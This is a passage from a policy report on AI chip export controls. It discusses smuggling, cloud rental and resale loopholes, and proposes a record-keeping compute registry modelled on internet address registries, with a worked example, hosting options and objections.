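The exemption may leave a gap. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The size of the gap will depend largely on how strictly BIS checks who ultimately controls an exempt buyer. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.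 Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from poor records. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but this does not prove that the company sent chips there. Epoch AI therefore allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

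### Renting chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country without importing any. It sends its data to a data centre there, trains the model and brings it back as a file. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

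Until late 2026, American rules generally allowed cloud companies to rent computing time to Chinese companies, provided they did not serve sanctioned customers or prohibited uses. The smuggling estimates therefore leave out these rentals. A November 2026 rule restricted large rentals to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand.

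The rule attaches conditions to chip exports. Tang and Tran report that policy specialists they consulted thought this approach "quite doable" for data centres overseas. Chips inside the United States are harder to cover because foreign customers can use them remotely without anyone exporting them.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to settle that question by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that export controls also apply to cloud computing. BIS could then require a licence for some foreign use of American data centres. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026. Because the November rule applies to exports, it does not depend on the bill.

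Rented computing time is in some ways easier to police than chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. But the company has to know who its customer is, and Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China hid behind intermediaries in countries with lax rules.

Tighter rules on one route can also increase use of the other. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia might buy smuggled ones, and a company that can import H200s legally has less need to rent. Some customers might move to non-American cloud companies. Officials who count only smuggled chips would miss much of this and could mistake a shift towards renting for a success.

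### Reselling chips and unused hours

Most second-hand trade in chips is lawful. A company in Texas can sell its old servers to one in Ohio without an export licence. Whether a sale abroad needs one depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also covers sales within the five newly restricted countries, so one Malaysian company selling advanced chips to another may need permission from the US government. The supply of second-hand chips could grow quickly, since American data centres are already retiring H200s.

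Computing time has a resale market too, because companies often reserve more than they use. Suppose a start-up reserves 512 chips for a year at $2 an hour each and finishes four months early. The remaining 120 days come to about 1.47 million chip-hours (512 × 24 × 120), which cost $2.9 million. If the start-up can resell them at $1.50 each, it recovers $2.2 million. Without a buyer it loses the full $2.9 million, since unused hours expire.

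Amazon opened a marketplace in 2012 where customers could sell the rest of a reserved server contract. Specialist markets for AI chips followed. The San Francisco Compute Company sells blocks of time on large clusters and lets customers resell hours they don't need, while Vast.ai connects renters with owners of spare chips. These markets reduce waste and give small buyers access to capacity that larger companies had reserved.

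A resale market can also help or hinder enforcement, depending on who runs it. A venue that handles both sides of the sale and checks their identities has a record of every change of user. If a customer privately passes on its login or reserved hours, the cloud company still sees the original name on the account.

### Why legalising the trade would not always help

Address registries can see the registered holder of a block more easily than a tenant who leases it, just as chip records show a Malaysian cloud provider but not its Chinese customer. By approving sales, the registries gave address buyers a reason to report them. The registries could approve sales because they had no objection to most of the buyers.

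The United States restricts chip sales to keep computing power from certain buyers. Approving their purchases would improve its records but let them have the chips the rule was meant to deny them. An amnesty in exchange for registration would have the same problem, and barred buyers would have little reason to trust it.

The H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, gives some evidence that legal sales can shrink the gray market. The United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips to China by July. Washington then lifted the restriction, and Epoch AI reported that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. China soon limited H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

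Legal sales large enough to replace smuggling might give China more computing power than the smugglers did. The largely unused cap on H200 sales in 2026 would have allowed an estimated 890,000 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 by Epoch AI's measure. Smugglers are thought to have moved 660,000 H100 equivalents in the previous two years.

Selling only older chips might reduce the loss, but buyers would still pay smugglers for the newest ones if the difference in performance was large enough. Tang and Tran point out that Washington has not decided whether its controls should cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops. A government that wanted only to slow China down could accept some legal sales in return for better records, but one that wanted to deny China the computing power could not.

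## What would a compute registry designed from this record look like?

The history of address registries suggests that a chip registry should only keep records. Export agencies, research councils and chip sellers would decide who gets chips after consulting the registry. The table answers the main design questions on that basis and gives the alternative to each answer, with its drawbacks.

| Question | Choice | Alternative | Cost of the choice |
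|---|---|---|---|
| Who records and who rations? | Separate bodies | One registry for both | The record keeper has no chips to withhold |
| When do entries change? | At every sale, move, large rental, failure or change of owner | Holders confirm their details once a year | More reports to file |
| Who sees the entries? | Buyers, researchers and inspectors each see different fields | A public directory like whois | Fewer people can spot errors |
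| Does the registry list users? | Yes, above a size limit | Owners only | Cloud companies must name large customers |
| Who has to show need? | Applicants for subsidised chips or computing time | Every buyer | Rich companies can buy more than they use |
| What counts as need? | Present use, plus a starter grant | Forecasts | Fast-growing applicants must reapply often |
| Is there a holding period? | 24 months on subsidised chips, for rental as well as sale | The same period on every chip | Some companies can still hoard chips bought at full price |
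| Who do limits apply to? | The ultimate owner | Each company or account | Staff must investigate ownership |
| Who checks the staff? | A second employee on every change, and yearly outside audits | An audit every five years | Slower updates and higher fees |
| Who hears appeals? | An independent panel with a deadline | National courts alone | The registry pays for cases it may lose |
| What is its legal form? | One company for the records, another for penalties | A single company | Duplicate overheads |
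| What if it fails? | Copies abroad and a stand-in operator | Its own backups | More copies to protect |

### Separating the record from the rationing

AFRINIC did both jobs, and each put the other at risk. An employee could steal addresses because the registry had a pool to give away, and a dispute over how one member used its share left the registry unable to hold elections or make policy for anyone else.

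*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates record-keeping from export decisions in its plan for pausing very large training runs. Chip makers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global registry. The registry would have no say over exports, but governments could use its data to refuse licences to exporters whose reports looked suspicious.

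Rules on who may buy also change faster than ownership does. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills headed for the US defence bill, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A registry that decided who may buy would attract lobbying and lawsuits with every change of policy.

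A registry that only keeps records has nothing to withhold from buyers who neglect their entries, so export agencies and chip designers would have to require an up-to-date entry before they approved or shipped another order. The registry could also take a refundable deposit. For example, a buyer could deposit $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, or 5% of the price, and get back $300 for each year its entry was correct. Careless buyers would lose money, but the deposit would not deter smugglers, who can make $15,000 or more on each chip.

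### Need tests, holding periods and limits per owner

A company that pays full price for chips already has a reason not to buy more than it uses. The case for a need test is stronger where somebody sells chips or computing time below the market price, because every extra applicant then stands to make a profit.

Staff could apply the address registries' 1996 limits, which would cap a grant at four times present use or twice the forecast, whichever is smaller. A university group that keeps 20 chips busy and forecasts 500 could get at most 80. Once it was using all 80, it could apply for 320, and its next application could take it past 500. Cloud logs would let staff check present use far more easily than address registries could count machines. A group with no chips would get nothing under this formula, so new groups would need a starter grant, like the /24 that ARIN gives newcomers.

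A 24-month holding period would normally cost a speculator about $12,000 in book value on a $30,000 chip. The rule should also cover rental, because some organizations that received addresses from ARIN's IPv6 reserve rented out the ones they could not sell. A recipient whose plans changed could return its chips for the price it paid, minus depreciation.

A compute registry should allocate both rations and votes by ultimate owner. The address registries' reform shows why this is hard to write into rules. ASO AC's *RIR Governance Document*, the third draft of the replacement for ICP-2, would let 15% of a registry's members, or 1,000 if that is fewer, request a review of whether it follows the rules. At AFRINIC, a little over 300 members would be enough. Each legal entity would count once, so a member could not gain weight from extra votes, but someone who controlled that many member companies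 might still qualify. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) records requests for safeguards to stop members from one country or affiliated group from starting a registry's removal. Under the third draft, registries must prevent any affiliated group from gaining control, but each has to work out how.

### Staff, courts and backup copies

Under the draft, an outside auditor would check each address registry at least once every five years. That would be too infrequent for a chip registry, since chips may lose most of their competitive value in that time. A yearly audit could compare the chip registry's entries with the foundries' output and the designers' shipments, a check that AFRINIC's auditors could not make for addresses.

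A confidential registry could keep part of the public scrutiny that helped expose the AFRINIC theft. It would publish a daily fingerprint of its ledger, a short number that changes if anyone alters any entry. Researchers with an approved copy could use it to check whether staff had rewritten an old record, but not whether the original entry was true.

Court intervention is harder to plan for. The draft requires each address registry to offer its members a quick, independent way to settle disputes, with enforceable results. But it preserves the courts' power to grant temporary orders, so a judge could still issue the kind of injunction that paralysed AFRINIC. The draft also requires a registry to have its legal home in its own region, but AFRINIC already met that condition.

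A treaty could give a chip registry immunity from national courts, but an owner whom it had wronged would then depend entirely on the registry's own panel. A milder protection would be to split the registry into two companies. One would hold the records and the money to maintain them, while the other signed contracts, imposed penalties and faced lawsuits. Freezing the second company's accounts would not stop the first from updating the records. A litigant could still ask the court to treat the two companies as one, and might succeed.

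The draft also provides for a temporary emergency operator. ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries (three of the four) could put it in charge for 90 days at a time. A registry in trouble could also ask for help itself, and would get its services back once it had shown it could run them. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026) would also bar amendments to the rules during such an emergency.

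The successor needs the records before the registry fails, since a court might forbid the failing registry to hand them over. For chips, each copy of the full list would be a target for thieves and spies. The registry could encrypt the copies and divide the key among five custodians so that any three could open them. One dishonest custodian could not read the list alone, and the successor could still open it if two custodians were lost.

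### A purchase of 10,000 chips

Suppose a Swedish cloud company orders 10,000 chips. The packaging plant reports 10,000 serial numbers and the data needed to check each chip's signature. The foundry separately reports that it shipped 10,400 processors for the order, and the plant reports the other 400 as rejects. If the plant had claimed 500 rejects, auditors would want to see them. Registering chips at the factory avoids repeating the problem of legacy addresses.

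The designer ships the chips only after it and the buyer have each reported the sale. Registry staff identify the people who control the Swedish company, speak to an officer by video and look for the same names behind other holders, to catch anyone who tries what Golestan did. Because the buyer paid full price, it faces no need test or holding period, but it does pay a $15 million deposit.

Six months later the company rents 4,000 of the chips to a Chilean drug developer for two years. If each chip matches an H100, the rental totals 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit above which American rules require a licence for Chinese-controlled customers. The cloud company reports the tenant, its ultimate owner, the number of chips and the dates, but nothing about the tenant's work. The tenant must report any large share of the chips that it passes on to others. Internet address registries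 keep no such record of leases.

Recording tenants would also help catch split orders. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of six cloud providers would have 4,200, but each provider would have rented it fewer than the American limit of about 760. The registry could add up the orders if the company had given the same owner's name each time.

A year after delivery, the Swedish company sells 2,000 chips to a Malaysian data-centre operator for $24,000 each. The sale needs an American licence, so the registry keeps the entry pending until BIS confirms that it has granted one. The seller remains responsible for the chips until the buyer has confirmed their serial numbers and a location check has shown that they are in Malaysia. Sellers of internet addresses could transfer a block privately and remain listed in whois as its holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for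 AI* (Belfield, 2024) would also hold the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, so that every company in the chain has a reason to vet its customers.

Three months later, 150 of the 2,000 chips stop responding. The registry asks the operator for an explanation and sends inspectors at short notice. They find 110 of the chips unplugged in a storeroom but cannot find the other 40. The registry marks those 40 as missing, tells BIS and refuses to register the operator's new purchases until the operator accounts for them. The entries for the other 1,960 chips stay valid. AFRINIC, by contrast, demanded that Cloud Innovation return every address it held.

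A version of the Chip Security Act published by the House Select Committee on China would also require a report when a chip is found somewhere other than the place named in the licence application. In the example, the Swedish company would have to make that report.

The Malaysian operator appeals, arguing that a recycler destroyed the missing chips. An independent panel has 60 days to decide, and meanwhile the operator may receive chips it has already ordered. The operator produces destruction certificates for 25 of the serial numbers and nothing for the other 15. The panel closes those 25 entries, lifts the ban and fines the operator $360,000, the resale value of the 15 chips. A court could still review the ruling on limited grounds. The 60-day deadline is meant to prevent another dispute as long as Cloud Innovation's.

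The ledger changes as follows:

| After | Swedish company, not rented out | Rented to Chilean company | Malaysian operator | Missing | Scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rental | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resale | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,960 | 40 | 0 |
| Appeal | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,960 | 15 | 25 |

These rules work best on a company that intends to stay in business. If the Malaysian operator had been a front for smugglers, all 2,000 chips might have disappeared after the first location check, and the operator could have closed before anyone fined it. The Swedish seller would then have been the only company left to question. The rules would also fail to catch a bribed recycler who issued 25 false certificates.

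### Who could run it?

A national export agency could start a registry soonest. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed an American chip registry in 2024, found that only two or three companies would need to register newly made chips, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. An executive order could create the requirement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, was short of money and only Congress could provide more.

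Tracking resales would be much harder for the agency. The United States had no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. It would have to expand its foreign direct product rules, which extend American export law to some goods made abroad. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the surveillance.

Congress has already considered a national record of exported chips. The House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. According to the bill-summary service PolicyRisk, it would also have authorised the department to record each exported chip's location and end user. Newsroom America reports that the department could choose to rely on companies' own statements of where their chips are. A registry built only on those statements would have the same weakness as whois.

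Chip-producing states could share the work. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the safety standards of an International AI Agency. The registry could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would come next, then security features in the chips. Eventually, countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy large quantities of advanced chips.

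One possible club is Pax Silica, a partnership on AI and chip supply chains. The United States launched it at a summit in December 2025, and ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The EU joined the same month. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists its aims as secure supply chains and closer coordination, so a registry would be a new task for the group.

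A treaty body could have wider membership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty plan by Scher and colleagues, relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or, alternatively, a regime among the main chip-producing countries. But the nuclear precedent was slow. Belfield notes that the agency's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding.

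An industry non-profit would most resemble the address registries, and CSET's idea of a trusted third party could take this form. The companies it checked would be its members and would fund it. That arrangement suits networks better than chip owners, because networks rely on each other's entries.

| Host | Control over new chips | Reach over later owners | Could it include China? | What could stop it |
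|---|---|---|---|---|
| National export agency | Strong, through licences | Weak without new American rules abroad | No | A change of government or a lack of funds |
| Club of producing states | Strong while producers stay together | Through each member's laws | Unlikely | A major producer leaving |
| Treaty body | Depends on its members' laws | Inspections that members have agreed to | Yes, if China signs | A major power refusing inspectors |
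| Industry non-profit | Strong if designers refuse unregistered buyers | Through contracts | Unlikely | A court order or loss of funding |

A club of countries looks like the most practical host for a registry meant to curb smuggling. The club could hire an independent operator to keep the records and leave licensing to each member's export agency. A registry meant to verify limits on training would need a treaty body, because China is one of the countries those limits would most need to bind.

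### Cost

Belfield puts advanced AI chips at fewer than one in 400,000 chips made, so the registry would cover a very small part of the industry. A fee of 0.05% on the first sale would cost the Swedish company $150,000 on its $300 million order. It would raise about $215 million a year if Nvidia's data-centre revenue continued at its latest quarterly rate. Much of the budget would go on inspectors, so its size would depend on how often they visited. Resales should be free, because a fee would give sellers a reason to hide them.

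The burden on small owners is a better objection. A large cloud company can hire staff to file reports, but a university with 50 chips may have only one administrator. Exempting small purchases would help, but smugglers could then split their orders to qualify. Simpler forms and less frequent checks would reduce the burden on small owners while keeping their chips in the registry.

### Surveillance

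The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of location checks does not cover the registry itself, which would reveal who rents large amounts of computing power and from whom.

Companies have blocked inspections before because they feared losing trade secrets. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. Belfield suggests limiting visits to the largest clusters and examining only randomly chosen chips or racks there.

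Convergence Analysis raises the longer-term worry that a registry, which restricts nobody by itself, would make later restrictions easier to enforce, such as caps on how much compute a company may own. The founding law could forbid other uses of the data, but a later legislature could change it. Opponents of such caps therefore have a reasonable ground for opposing the registry too.

### Entrenched incumbents

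An organisation that holds the only list is hard to replace. After objections that the NRO recorded, the third draft of the new address rules drops the existing registries' veto over new ones and requires two-thirds support instead. It also lets ICANN disregard a vote against a new registry when it comes from a registry that would lose territory or revenue.

Address holders would still find it hard to leave a bad registry under the second draft of the ICP-2 revision. BTW Media's *ICP-2 revision after AFRINIC* (2026) scored that draft 41 out of 100, including 3 out of 20 for moving customers elsewhere. BTW Media is a partisan critic of the registries and devised the scoring itself.

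If chip owners could choose between competing registries, many would pick the laxest. A single ledger with a replaceable operator would avoid this. The club or treaty body could own the records and invite bids to run them every few years. Each change of operator would cause some disruption, and a company near the end of its contract would have little reason to invest.

Large chip owners could also come to dominate the registry that checks them. Giving each ultimate owner one vote would prevent the biggest cloud companies from outvoting everyone else, but they could still influence the registry by lobbying and by assigning staff to its committees.

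### States that will not join

Chow reported that Beijing denounced the American chip measures in July 2026. Beijing would probably see a registry run by the United States and its allies as part of the same effort. Some other countries might stay out of the registry to attract business as "compute havens", Belfield's term for places that offer chips without oversight.

Belfield would cut off havens' supply of new chips, since countries cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long. This depends on the main producers acting together, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allows only some countries to have advanced chips.

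This leverage is weaker over China, which the United States already denies its best chips. Belfield argues that his agreement would offer China a way to regain access in return for verified safeguards. The United States would have to be willing to sell, however, and Congress is moving in the opposite direction. Chips made in Chinese factories would also be missing from the registry. A registry without China could still track chips sold to everyone else and help investigators find where some were leaving the legal market, but it could not measure China's total computing power.
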